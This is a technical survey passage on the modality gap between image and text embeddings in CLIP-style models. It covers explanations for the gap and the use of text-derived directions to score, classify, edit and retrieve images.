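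The gap vector is concentrated in a few of the embedding's coordinates. Schrodi and colleagues compared the image mean and the text mean coordinate by coordinate. Most were nearly equal, but a few differed greatly, and two of these were enough to separate the modalities perfectly. In one CLIP model, Levi and Gilboa counted nine coordinates that indicate whether an embedding came from an image or a text. The loss depends only on dot products, so rotating all the embeddings together could spread the gap over every coordinate without changing the loss. The concentration must therefore come from the architecture or the training algorithm.

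Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction contains 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding, across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. They used the direction along which image and text embeddings together vary most, estimating it on half of the data and testing it on the other half. The result would have been trivial if they had fitted the direction to the means, since the difference between two means is one vector. The direction also changed very little from one dataset to another. A researcher can therefore estimate it on one collection of images and captions and expect it to be nearly right for another, although this stability implies nothing about the rest of the distribution.

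### Cones before training

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the random weights that training starts from. In an untrained ResNet, the embeddings of two images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and embeddings fell in a narrow cone even when the inputs were random noise. They proved that a random layer followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, usually makes two vectors point in more similar directions, and a deep network repeats this many times. When they initialised one network 25 times, each set of random weights produced a different cone. CLIP's two encoders would therefore start with their embeddings in different regions even if both received the same data.

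To see whether training merely preserves this separation, they trained two CLIP models from scratch on COCO. In the first, the distance between the image and text means rose from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the starting distance to 0.04, but it grew to 0.75 by the end. The starting position thus accounts for a good part of the final gap, but training can produce a large gap even when the embeddings start close together.

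### Gaps between two sets of images

A gap can also form when both encoders take the same kind of data. Fahim and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder and trained the pair on 2,048 photographs. They matched each photograph to itself, so there were no wrong pairs, and moved the two sets of embeddings together at the start to remove the initial gap. The loss fell to zero, but the means ended up 0.06 apart, and the two sets went from inseparable to perfectly separable.

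Fahim and colleagues argue that the gap comes from the loss and propose calling it the contrastive gap. The denominators in CLIP's loss push images away from other images' captions but not away from each other, so nothing directly prevents each modality from staying in a small region of its own. The number of dimensions also seems to matter. When they trained CLIP on 1,000 COCO pairs with three-dimensional embeddings, the image and text embeddings first formed arcs, then merged into rings and finally spread over the whole sphere.

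Mager and colleagues ran a similar test on handwritten digits. Their two encoders started with identical weights and received different random distortions of the same digit, such as rotations and added noise. They repeated the training at 14 fixed temperatures. Training at 0.01 produced a gap nearly as large as CLIP's, and from about 0.09 upwards the two encoders' embeddings overlapped.

| Experiment | Distance at the start | Distance after training | Linear separability after training |
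|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images and captions, ordinary start (Liang and colleagues) | 1.19 | 1.30 | – |
| COCO images and captions, gap removed at the start (Liang and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.75 | – |
| Photographs matched to themselves (Fahim and colleagues) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 100% |
| Distorted digits, temperature 0.01 (Mager and colleagues) | about 0 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Distorted digits, temperature 0.09 (Mager and colleagues) | about 0 | 0.07 | about 50% |

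Fahim and colleagues reproduced the separability of CLIP's image and text embeddings but hardly any of the distance between them, probably because their task was too easy. Once the loss reaches zero, no mistakes remain, but with distorted digits or real captions there are always some.

### Low temperature and unavoidable mistakes

Suppose an image's true caption has a cosine of $a$ with it, and some wrong caption has a higher cosine, $b$. At low temperature, the loss for that image is approximately

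$$\frac{b-a}{\tau}.$$

With $b - a = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this is 5, a heavy penalty for a small error. An encoder that cannot correct the ranking can still halve the penalty by halving all the differences between the image's similarities to the captions. Mager and colleagues point out that similarities this close together correspond to captions in a tight cluster. They give a less rigorous argument that the cluster must also be at a distance from the image, because the pull towards true captions and the push from wrong ones leave the common similarity somewhere between 0 and 1.

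Liang and colleagues had already found evidence that mismatched pairs and temperature work together. They moved CLIP's finished image and text embeddings towards or away from each other along the gap vector and recomputed the loss. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, it fell as the gap closed. They moved the embeddings along only one line, so some other arrangement could still have a lower loss. In a simulation with six pairs on a sphere, the repulsion appeared when two of the images were closer to each other's captions than to their own, and it disappeared when the researchers removed that mismatch. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) identifies the same two influences, temperature and mismatched pairs, by mathematically analysing how the embeddings move during training.

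In a related experiment, Levi and Gilboa moved only the image embeddings, towards or away from the origin. Moving them towards the origin lowered the loss for images that CLIP matched correctly and raised it for the others, and the overall loss was lowest near CLIP's actual position. They connect this to false negatives, which are captions that fit an image but count as wrong because they belong to another one. Images with common content have many such captions, and CLIP tends to embed these images closer to the direction of the mean, where scores differ less between captions and a mistake adds less to the loss. On this account, an off-centre shell lets the model vary its confidence from image to image, and the gap helps to match this variation between the two modalities.

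Temperature has the most direct experimental support of all the proposed causes. Mager and colleagues made the gap between their digit encoders appear or vanish by changing temperature alone. When they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a learned temperature that started at 0.01, the distance was 0.88. Raising the temperature to 0.70 during fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.02 and separability to 50%, but retrieval accuracy fell sharply.

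### Captions that leave things out

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to captions that describe only part of an image. The image encoder has no information about which details the caption will include, which limits how similar it can make the image's embedding to the caption's. Once the model reaches that limit, the loss can fall further only if mismatched pairs become less similar. Every mismatched pair joins an image with a text, so the model can achieve this by pushing the two modalities apart.

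They tested this on synthetic pictures of digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They kept the pictures the same and changed only how many attributes the captions listed. The gap shrank as the captions listed more attributes, and with complete captions, training closed even a gap that was large at the start. They then trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images, using full, half and quarter captions. Fuller captions again gave a smaller gap.

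Schrodi and colleagues also tested how this explanation relates to temperature. They took the model trained on full captions and continued training it on quarter captions, which make it less clear which caption belongs to which image. A model can become less confident by raising its temperature, which flattens all its probabilities at once, or by changing the embeddings. When the researchers froze the temperature, the gap grew considerably more than when the temperature could change, but the model's overall uncertainty ended up similar. Changing the gap therefore seems to be a second way to adjust confidence.

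*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports a comparable effect in a much simpler system. Two linear encoders placed points on a circle according to a shared hidden angle, and the experimenters added noise to the angle in one modality. The more noise they added, the more the two distributions differed.

Incomplete captions are not necessary for a gap, because two image encoders can develop one without any captions. They may still be the main reason that ordinary training data lead to so many mistakes that a low temperature penalizes. Distorted digits are an imperfect counterexample, since each distorted view can lack some detail that the other contains.

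### Proofs about ideal embeddings

The thresholds in Bangachev and colleagues' account of the sigmoid loss allow a gap but do not require one. The researchers also proved that a stronger condition forces separation. If every true pair has a positive dot product, every false pair has a negative one, and there are at least $d + 2$ pairs in $d$ dimensions, then some direction $h$ has a positive dot product with every image and a negative one with all but at most $d$ of the captions.

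The key step is to write $h$ as a sum of at most $d$ image embeddings with positive weights. A caption that belongs to none of those images has a negative dot product with each of them, and therefore with $h$. With ten billion pairs and about 1,000 dimensions, at most one caption in ten million can be an exception.

SigLIP models satisfy the condition only on average. In the eight models that Bangachev and colleagues examined, true pairs had a mean cosine of about 0.10 to 0.14 and false pairs a mean slightly below zero, but at least 5% of the false pairs in each model scored above zero. The image and text embeddings were still perfectly separable, so the theorem cannot fully explain the separation. CLIP is further from meeting the condition, since its random pairs have an average cosine of about 0.15. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between the image and text means.

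*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) derives which arrangement of embeddings minimizes the contrastive loss as the number of image-text pairs grows without limit. If the encoders can produce any arrangement, every image coincides with its caption and the gap is zero. The gap also closes if each modality must stay in a cone of fixed width, wherever the two cones begin. It remains only if images and texts are confined to different hyperplanes, which are flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the whole space. In that case, the angle between the two means shrinks to the smallest angle the hyperplanes allow.

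Yi and colleagues conclude that dimension collapse, the tendency of embeddings to leave some dimensions unused, causes the gap. CLIP's embeddings of COCO data do show this collapse. But the proof assumes that the angle between the image and text hyperplanes cannot reach zero, so it does not explain what keeps training from rotating them together.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, instead analysed the path that training takes. They treated embeddings as free points that move step by step to reduce the loss. Each caption feels a pull towards its own image and a push away from all images, weighted by the current matching probabilities. Suppose that, along some direction, every image has the coordinate $a$ and every caption the coordinate $b$. Caption $i$ then moves along that direction in proportion to

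$$\frac{(a-b)(1-S_i)}{2},$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of the probabilities that all the images assign to caption $i$. If each caption receives a total of exactly 1, the pull and the push cancel and the gap $a - b$ never changes. In all other directions, images and captions continue to align. The process ends with every pair separated by the same vector, at right angles to the variation within both modalities.

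That argument needs embeddings that do not vary along the gap, and another of their theorems explains how this happens. It assumes that the two clusters start out tight and far apart compared with their width, as Chowers and colleagues found for randomly initialised CLIP models. Captions on the side nearer the images receive a total probability above 1, so the push away from the images outweighs the pull towards them and these captions move back, while those on the far side receive less than 1 and move closer, which flattens the cluster along the gap.

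This is the most complete explanation so far of why the gap is orthogonal and nearly constant, but it predicts that an image and its caption differ only by the gap vector. In CLIP, they also remain about 0.84 apart in other directions. The explanation also assumes that each embedding can move independently, but a real encoder produces all its embeddings with the same weights.

Chowers and colleagues reject dimension collapse as the cause. A gap remained even when their simulations began with clusters that varied equally in every direction. They disagree with Yi and colleagues less than it seems, because the two proofs address different questions, namely what the lowest possible loss is and where training can stop. An arrangement with a gap can have almost the same loss as one without, so training can stop before the gap closes.

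The conflict with Schrodi and colleagues' result is harder to resolve. With complete captions, their initial gap closed, while the theorem implies that an initial gap between tight clusters should persist. Both results can hold if the total probabilities in the digit experiment stayed away from 1 long enough for the clusters to meet. With ordinary COCO captions, the starting point did matter, since Liang and colleagues' two models ended with gaps of 1.30 and 0.75 after the same training.

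## Scoring images along a text-derived direction

CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, but a direction computed from text can still rank images sensibly. A two-class zero-shot classifier relies on this, since it scores images along the difference between its two prompt embeddings. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), a study of synthetic images, also reports that CLIP's similarities are much lower between prompts and images than among prompts, but that classification accuracy falls far less.

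### Rankings under a constant gap

The usual explanation has two premises:

- A direction $v$ ranks captions correctly. For a gender direction, captions about men score higher than captions about women.
- Every image embedding $x_i$ equals its caption's embedding $y_i$ plus the same gap vector $g$.

It follows that

$$v\cdot x_i = v\cdot y_i + v\cdot g.$$

The last term is the same for every image, so $v$ ranks the images in the same order as their captions. The threshold between the two groups shifts by $v\cdot g$, which is zero if $v$ is perpendicular to the gap.

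In the toy space with the doctors, the two images differ from their captions by $(-0.2, 0, 2)$ on average. The text contrast and the single prompt "a man" give these scores:

| Direction | Caption "male doctor" | Caption "female doctor" | Image of the man | Image of the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "male doctor" minus "female doctor" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| "a man" | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

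Both directions rank the images correctly. Along the contrast direction, the midpoint between the captions is 0, which also separates the images. Along the "a man" direction, the midpoint is 1.0, and a classifier with that threshold would label both images female. The correct threshold for images is −1.0, which is 2 units lower because of the gap.

The single prompt's score is also more sensitive to small variations in the gap. If a second photograph of a woman had a modality coordinate of 0.4 instead of 1, its score with "a man" would be −0.6, higher than the man's −0.8. Its score on the contrast would still be −0.4, because the contrast has no modality component.

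In CLIP, the difference between an image embedding and its caption embedding includes a part that varies from pair to pair. On COCO, this part has a length of about 0.84, which is larger than the distance of about 0.70 from a typical caption to the average caption. If $e_i$ is this part for image $i$, the image's score contains an extra term $v\cdot e_i$. Two images can rank in the opposite order from their captions when their extra terms differ by more than their captions' scores do. However, only the component of $e_i$ along $v$ affects the score, and much of it averages out over many images. A text direction should therefore be better at separating photographs of men from photographs of women overall than at ordering two particular photographs.

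### Classifiers trained on one modality

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this argument for classifiers that learn their weights from data. They assume that the gap is constant, that image embeddings do not vary along it, and that they average to zero in the remaining dimensions. Under these conditions, any linear function that minimizes a quadratic loss on image embeddings plus a penalty on large weights gives the same output for an image and its caption.

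The proof is short. Let $W$ be the matrix of weights and $t$ the target output for an image, shifted so that the targets average to zero. Each image embedding can be written as $x = cg + r$, where $c$ is the same for all images and $r$ is at right angles to $g$ and averages to zero. The loss then splits into three terms:

$$c^2\|Wg\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|Wr - t\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

Any weight along $g$ increases the penalty and cannot reduce the other two terms, so the best $W$ has $Wg = 0$. Since $x = y + g$, $W$ then gives $Wx = Wy$.

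CLIP meets the zero-average condition less well than the reported figures suggest. After removing the gap direction from the image embeddings, Zhang and colleagues found that the coordinates of the mean embedding averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 512 coordinates, this gives the mean a length of about 0.45, which is large when every embedding has length 1. A classifier with an unpenalized bias term does not need this condition, because the bias can absorb the mean.

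To test the prediction, they trained classifiers to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO from either image embeddings or caption embeddings, and tested each classifier on both types. Some classifiers were linear and others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small nonlinear networks. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each kind of object and averages the results. A random classifier scored 4.4.

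| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on the same modality | Tested on the other modality | Other modality, with centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Images | 67.9 | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| Linear | Captions | 66.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 |
| MLP | Images | 71.6 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| MLP | Captions | 68.3 | 59.3 | 61.7 |

Most of what the classifiers learned carries over to the other modality, but the theorem predicts no loss. Some of the loss comes from the labels rather than the geometry, because the labels describe the images and captions leave some objects out. A linear classifier trained on captions and applied to images, which is the relevant case for text-derived directions, lost 18 points. Centring did not recover them, although it raised the F1 score pooled over all objects from 53.2 to 57.8.

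Zhang and colleagues also report that a classifier's predictions for an image and for its caption agreed 95 to 99% of the time. Even the random classifier reached 86%, because most of the 80 objects are absent from any given picture.

The drop from text to images was larger on ImageNet. A linear classifier trained on 64,000 sentences, made by inserting 1,000 class names into 80 templates, correctly classified 99.7% of other such sentences but only 49.5% of images. A classifier trained on images scored 70.9% on images and 85.2% on the sentences. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of variety in templated text. Sentences with different class names are easy to separate along many directions, and training on them does not favor the directions along which images differ.

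### Finding and repairing errors with sentences

If sentences can replace images as test inputs, a user can check how an image classifier handles situations without having photographs of them. Zhang and colleagues tried this on classifiers with known weaknesses, using three datasets. In Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with the background. On FairFace, they trained a gender classifier on faces sampled to match the racial make-up of Montana, so most racial groups were rare. dSpritesV contains simple coloured shapes, and its training images showed only orange triangles and green squares.

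For each combination of attributes, they wrote sentences, embedded them and gave the embeddings to the image-trained classifier. The average probability of the correct class served as a prediction of accuracy on real images:

| Group | Accuracy predicted from text (%) | Accuracy on images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6 | 32.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3 | 65.2 |
| Black faces | 91.3 | 90.0 |
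| Green triangles | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Orange squares | 29.9 | 3.4 |
| Pink triangles | 50.4 | 98.6 |
| Red triangles | 56.5 | 99.5 |

The predictions for Waterbirds are very close. For the shapes, the sentences correctly identified the two groups with the worst results, but they also predicted failures on pink and red triangles, which the classifier classified almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correct finding because the training set contained no pink shapes, but the accuracy on images contradicts this.

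Across all groups, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.65 on Waterbirds, 0.56 on FairFace and 0.70 on dSpritesV. With 20 generated images per group instead of sentences, the correlations were 0.60, 0.43 and 0.46. On FairFace, the correlation with sentences was only 0.21 until the researchers combined the attributes into more fluent sentences.

The same sentences can show which attributes influence a classifier. Adding "ocean" to a description of a bird raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, while "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19.

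To correct the errors, Zhang and colleagues continued training the classifier on sentences about the groups it got wrong. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 32.3% to 55.6%, and on landbirds on water from 65.2% to 82.7%. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell by about one point. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains to improve the worst-performing group and needs a background label for every training image, reached 73.7% on waterbirds on land. The extra training had little effect on FairFace, where accuracy on Black faces rose by less than one point.

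Training on text can also slightly improve an ordinary image classifier. Kim, Bae and Kim (2025), in *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*, trained a linear classifier on CLIP image embeddings, then continued training it on machine-written descriptions of each class. Accuracy rose on all nine datasets, by 3.8 points on a set of bird species but only 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Four other collections of descriptions reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adding text does not always help.

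### Training on text alone

Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022), in *I can't believe there's no images!*, trained a language model to perform tasks from CLIP text embeddings, without any training images for those tasks, then gave it image embeddings at test time. On visual entailment, which asks whether a sentence follows from a picture, its accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 77.7% for a model trained on images. The gap was larger for captioning, where it scored 95.3 and the image-trained model scored 113.2 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions.

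These results depended on adding random noise to the text embeddings during training. In a version of the captioning task where the same caption served as input and target, the score was 80.5 with noise and 16.4 without it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 in each of 768 coordinates, which gave it a length of about 2.2, more than twice that of the embedding. Gu and colleagues suggest that noise makes the model insensitive to shifts in directions that don't matter for the task.

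A separate experiment tested the constant part of the gap between text and image embeddings by adding one fixed vector to every text embedding during training and leaving the test images unchanged. A random vector of length 0.8, about the size of CLIP's gap, lowered the captioning score from 94.4 to 89.3. Moving the text embeddings towards the images by the average difference gave 92.8, so removing the average gap did not improve captioning.

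Noise with the same mean and covariance as the differences between COCO image and caption embeddings did raise the score, from 94.3 to 106.5. The variable part of the gap therefore seems to do more harm than the constant part. In a case study of four image-caption pairs, changing the animal or its position also moved the text embeddings more consistently than the image embeddings. Four pairs are weak evidence, but incidental changes in lighting or background would make the image embeddings move less consistently.

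### Agreement between text and image directions

Let $m$ be the difference between the mean embeddings of two groups of images, such as men and women. If $v$ has length 1, the groups' average scores along it differ by

$$v\cdot m = \|m\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the text direction and the image difference. A cosine well below 1 need not ruin the ranking. Suppose both groups are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and their means are four standard deviations apart. Along $m$ itself, a random member of the higher group beats a random member of the lower one 99.8% of the time. This probability is the AUROC, and 50% is chance. Along a text direction with a cosine of 0.5, the AUROC is still 92%, but with a cosine of 0.15 it falls to 66%.

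Few studies have directly measured this cosine in CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues found cosines of 0.09 to 0.20 between image and text probes for linking attributes to objects. CLIP is unusually weak at this task, so image and text probes for simpler concepts probably agree better.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a much higher average cosine of 0.65, with a range of 0.56 to 0.82, between learned concept directions and CLIP's text embeddings of the same concepts. But the text embeddings of different concepts had an average similarity of 0.69 with one another, so the component they all share could account for the whole 0.65. A text contrast would remove that component.

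Text and image directions for gender may also involve different stereotypes. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) used association tests, which check, for example, whether "career" is closer to "male" than to "female". Image embeddings showed a significant bias linking gender with career, while text embeddings were typically biased on race and on the link between gender and science. The gender-science effect was large and negative in text but smaller, positive and not significant in images. A text contrast for gender can therefore include associations that the image embeddings lack and miss others that they contain.

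Better measurements exist for models that generate both images and text. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared text-derived and image-derived directions in the internal activations of such models. For five of eight concepts, the cosine between the two directions was between 0.14 and 0.60, far above the ±0.03 expected from random directions. The cosines for the other three, size, distance and left versus right, were around zero. These models differ too much from CLIP for the numbers to apply to it, but the weak result for spatial concepts is consistent with CLIP's near-chance accuracy on captions about position.

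### Text directions for other encoders

Text-derived directions can also score images from encoders that never saw any text. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed ImageNet images through CLIP and through another vision model. They then fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ so that $W^\top f(x) + b$ came as close as possible to CLIP's image embedding, where $f(x)$ is the other model's output. The score along a text direction becomes

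$$v\cdot(W^\top f(x) + b) = (Wv)\cdot f(x) + v\cdot b,$$

so $Wv$ is the corresponding direction in the other model's space. Fitting the map requires only images, and each new concept costs one pass through CLIP's text encoder.

A vision model trained without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy this way. For 28 attributes of objects and animals in a dataset called RIVAL10, the scores from an ordinary ImageNet model had an AUROC of 0.8. Under the idealized assumptions above, that corresponds to group means about 1.2 standard deviations apart, enough to rank images usefully but with many errors. Results also depended on what the other model had learned. Most models were barely better than chance at reading digits, a skill of little use for ImageNet, but most recognised colours better than CLIP did.

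For image search, Moayeri and colleagues set thresholds from the images' own scores, for example at three standard deviations above the mean. This fits the transfer argument, because a constant gap changes thresholds but not rankings. They also scored "dog", "on the beach" and "at sunset" separately and kept the images that passed all three tests. To exclude snow, they required a low score for "snow", which avoids CLIP's trouble with negation.

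Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, measured the strength of a concept in an image using centred embeddings. They averaged the embeddings of several captions about the concept, centred the concept and image embeddings, and took the cosine between them. Bhalla and colleagues confirmed that the average cosine between COCO images and captions is zero after centring, so a positive strength indicates more similarity than usual.

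A centred prompt is in effect a contrast with the average prompt, so even concepts with no opposite, such as "tiger", have a direction. A negative strength means only that the image is less similar to the concept than the average image in the collection used for centring. The concept may still be present in the image.

### Text embeddings as averages of images

In theory, text and image directions should agree somewhat. Contrastive training pulls the embedding of "dog" towards those of all the images with that caption, so it should end up related to their average. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this idea to explain how text embeddings acquire a hierarchy of concepts, such as labrador, dog and animal.

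By their definition, embeddings follow a hierarchy if each broad concept has a higher cosine similarity with every concept beneath it than with any concept on another branch. They tested this on ImageNet's classes by averaging the image embeddings for each concept. In pretrained CLIP, 3% of the concepts on other branches broke the rule, compared with 33% after they shuffled the hierarchy. Averages of raw pixels also did better than chance, with 27% breaking the rule compared with 51% by chance. Text embeddings from an untrained encoder broke the rule far more often than those from trained CLIP, so the text encoder must learn its hierarchy during training.

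For the proof, Nguyen and colleagues held the image embeddings fixed and found the text embeddings that minimize a simplified contrastive loss with a penalty on length. The caption of a labrador picture may say "labrador", "dog" or "animal". If the captions for each concept cover all its subtypes evenly, then apart from sampling noise the best text embedding for concept $k$ is

$$a_k = c_k(\mu_k - \xi_k\,\bar\mu).$$

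Here $\mu_k$ is the average image embedding for the concept and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all images. The numbers $c_k$ and $\xi_k$ depend on how often captions name the concept. If the noise and the subtracted term are small, the text embeddings preserve every comparison that holds by a clear margin in the image averages. The share of violations in text therefore cannot exceed the combined share of violations and near-violations in images.

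For CLIP's actual loss, the proof holds only when the penalty is very strong. In simulations, however, the hierarchy also passed to the text embeddings when the penalty was weak. Violations rose substantially when the researchers scrambled the pairing of images with the broader terms, so the result depends on that pairing. Concepts that no caption mentions all receive the same text embedding, so no contrast can distinguish them.

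The formula has a consequence for text contrasts. If captions name two concepts equally often, their values of $c_k$ and $\xi_k$ are equal, and

$$a_1 - a_2 = c\,(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

The text contrast is then exactly parallel to the difference between the two groups of images. Real CLIP fits this description much less closely, because its image embeddings also change during training and its captions are uneven and incomplete. The formula still suggests how a text contrast could include spurious attributes. If most pictures captioned "waterbird" show water, their average includes the water, and "waterbird" minus "landbird" points partly from land to water.

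## Shifting image embeddings by text differences

Scoring an image along a text direction measures a concept in its embedding. Adding the direction to the embedding changes that concept, for example to turn the embedding of a woman doctor into that of a man doctor. *Joint Visual-Textual Embedding for Multimodal Style Search* (2019), which predates CLIP, describes a shopping search that adds the embeddings of desired attributes to that of a product photograph and subtracts those of undesired ones. Editing an embedding is harder than scoring it, because errors that don't change how images rank can still move an embedding to the wrong place.

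### Where a shifted embedding lands

In the toy space with the doctors, the text contrast is $(0, 1, 0)$ and the image of the woman is $(0.8, -0.4, 1)$. Adding 0.8 times the contrast gives $(0.8, 0.4, 1)$, which is the image of the man. Adding the whole contrast overshoots, because the two images differ less in gender than their captions do. The length of a direction therefore matters when shifting an embedding, although it has no effect on a ranking. Adding the embedding of "a man" instead of a contrast gives $(0.8, 0.1, 0)$, which is halfway between the images and the texts.

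The difference between two text embeddings is rarely parallel to the corresponding difference between image embeddings. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the text direction can still rank images well. But to move an image embedding the full distance from one group to the other, the step along the text direction must be twice that distance. The step also moves the embedding about 1.7 times that distance perpendicular to the image difference, possibly into a region with no image embeddings.

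Adding a vector changes the embedding's length as well. For an embedding $x$ of length 1 and a step $\lambda d$,

$$\|x + \lambda d\|^2 = 1 + 2\lambda\, x\cdot d + \lambda^2\|d\|^2.$$

Rescaling the result to length 1 corrects the length but not the sideways movement.

### Rotating towards a text difference

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, introduced unCLIP, an image generator whose decoder turns a CLIP image embedding back into a picture. To edit a photograph, they embed a caption of the current picture and a caption of the desired one. They subtract the first embedding from the second and rescale the difference to length 1:

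$$d = \frac{t(\text{new}) - t(\text{old})}{\|t(\text{new}) - t(\text{old})\|}.$$

They call this vector a text diff. Instead of adding it, they rotate the image embedding towards it, which keeps the length at 1 throughout. This is spherical interpolation. If $\omega$ is the angle between $x$ and $d$, the embedding after a fraction $\theta$ of the rotation is

$$x_\theta = \frac{\sin((1-\theta)\,\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,x + \frac{\sin(\theta\,\omega)}{\sin\omega}\,d.$$

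The fraction increases from 0 to a maximum that is typically between 0.25 and 0.50.

The cat-and-dog example shows one step. The image was $x = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which the classifier labelled "dog". The text diff from dog to cat is $(0.71, -0.71, 0)$, at an angle of 98° to the image. With $\theta = 0.25$, the formula gives

$$x_{0.25} = 0.97\,x + 0.42\,d = (0.88,\ 0.48,\ 0).$$

The cat score rises from 0.168 to 0.246 and the dog score falls from 0.224 to 0.134, so the label changes to "cat". Simply adding the original difference, $(0.28, -0.28, 0)$, gives $(0.88, 0.52, 0)$, which has length 1.02 and points in almost the same direction. The two methods agree less well when the original difference is very short or very long, because a text diff always has length 1, whether the two captions mean nearly the same thing or describe different animals.

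The usual range of $\theta$ allows large changes. If the text diff is orthogonal to the image embedding, the result at $\theta = 0.5$ is $0.71x + 0.71d$, which is as similar to the text diff as to the original image. If the text diff is also orthogonal to the mean image embedding, this rotation lowers the edited embedding's average cosine with other images from about 0.47 to about 0.33, moving it partway out of the cone that images occupy.

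In the published examples, the method turns a winter landscape into an autumn one, an adult lion into a cub and a Victorian house into a modern one. Ramesh and colleagues report that it also worked well with "a photo" as the old caption, or with no old caption. With no old caption, $d$ is just a text embedding, so the rotation moves the image embedding towards the region of the text embeddings.

Good pictures are weak evidence that the shifted embeddings resemble those of real images, because the decoder produced reasonable pictures even from raw text embeddings. Those pictures had an FID, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, of 16.55, compared with 7.99 when a second model first converted the caption into an image embedding. The edits also reuse noise that the researchers recovered from the original photograph. This noise contains details that the CLIP embedding lacks,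 so some of what stays the same in an edited picture comes from the noise rather than the embedding.

### Retrieval with SIMAT

Retrieval is a stricter test, because the shifted embedding has to be closest to that of a suitable real photograph. Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021), in *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, built a benchmark for this called SIMAT. It has 5,989 images, each labelled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a man sitting on a chair. Each of its 17,996 queries asks for a change to one of the three, for instance from "cat" to "dog". The query vector is

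$$x + \lambda\,\big(t(\text{target}) - t(\text{source})\big),$$

where $x$ is the image embedding and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the change. The search returns the image with the highest cosine similarity to this vector, excluding the original image.

A separate network, OSCAR, then estimates the probability that the retrieved image matches the target caption, such as "A dog sitting on the grass". The query succeeds if that probability is above 50%. The SIMAT score is the percentage of queries that succeed, weighted so that the most frequent changes count less. The score measures whether the subject, relation and object are right, but not whether the rest of the picture, such as its colours and lighting, stayed the same.

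CLIP scored 15.9 with $\lambda = 1$ and 35.4 with $\lambda = 3$. A larger $\lambda$ applies the change more strongly but gives the photograph less weight. With a very large $\lambda$, every query from "cat" to "dog" would return almost the same picture. Couairon and colleagues also replaced each photograph with the closest caption in the dataset and shifted that caption's embedding, which scored 39.7. Searching directly with the target caption scored 65.9.

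They then trained an extra linear layer on top of each frozen encoder, using COCO images and captions. The score rose to 48.2 with $\lambda = 1$, but only when they set the temperature to 0.1. A temperature of 0.01 was better for ordinary retrieval on COCO but worse for embedding arithmetic. More regular text embeddings did not improve the results on images. When the researchers applied the same shifts to captions, embeddings built from simple word vectors succeeded 94.4% of the time and CLIP's 82.4%, but on images they scored 47.5 and 48.2 respectively.

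Two later studies used SIMAT to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Oh, So and colleagues, 2022) uses points on the arc between an image embedding and its caption embedding as extra negative examples in the contrastive loss. Fahim and colleagues added loss terms that spread the embeddings evenly over the sphere and pull each image towards its caption.

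| Study | Model | SIMAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Couairon and colleagues | CLIP, $\lambda = 1$ | 15.9 |
| Couairon and colleagues | CLIP, $\lambda = 3$ | 35.4 |
| Couairon and colleagues | Linear layers trained on COCO, $\lambda = 1$ | 48.2 |
| Oh and colleagues | CLIP | 34.5 |
| Oh and colleagues | Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO | 42.3 |
| Oh and colleagues | Fine-tuning on COCO with mixed embeddings | 44.4 |
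| Fahim and colleagues | Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, $\lambda = 1$ | 36.0 |
| Fahim and colleagues | Fine-tuning on COCO with even spreading, $\lambda = 1$ | 42.5 |

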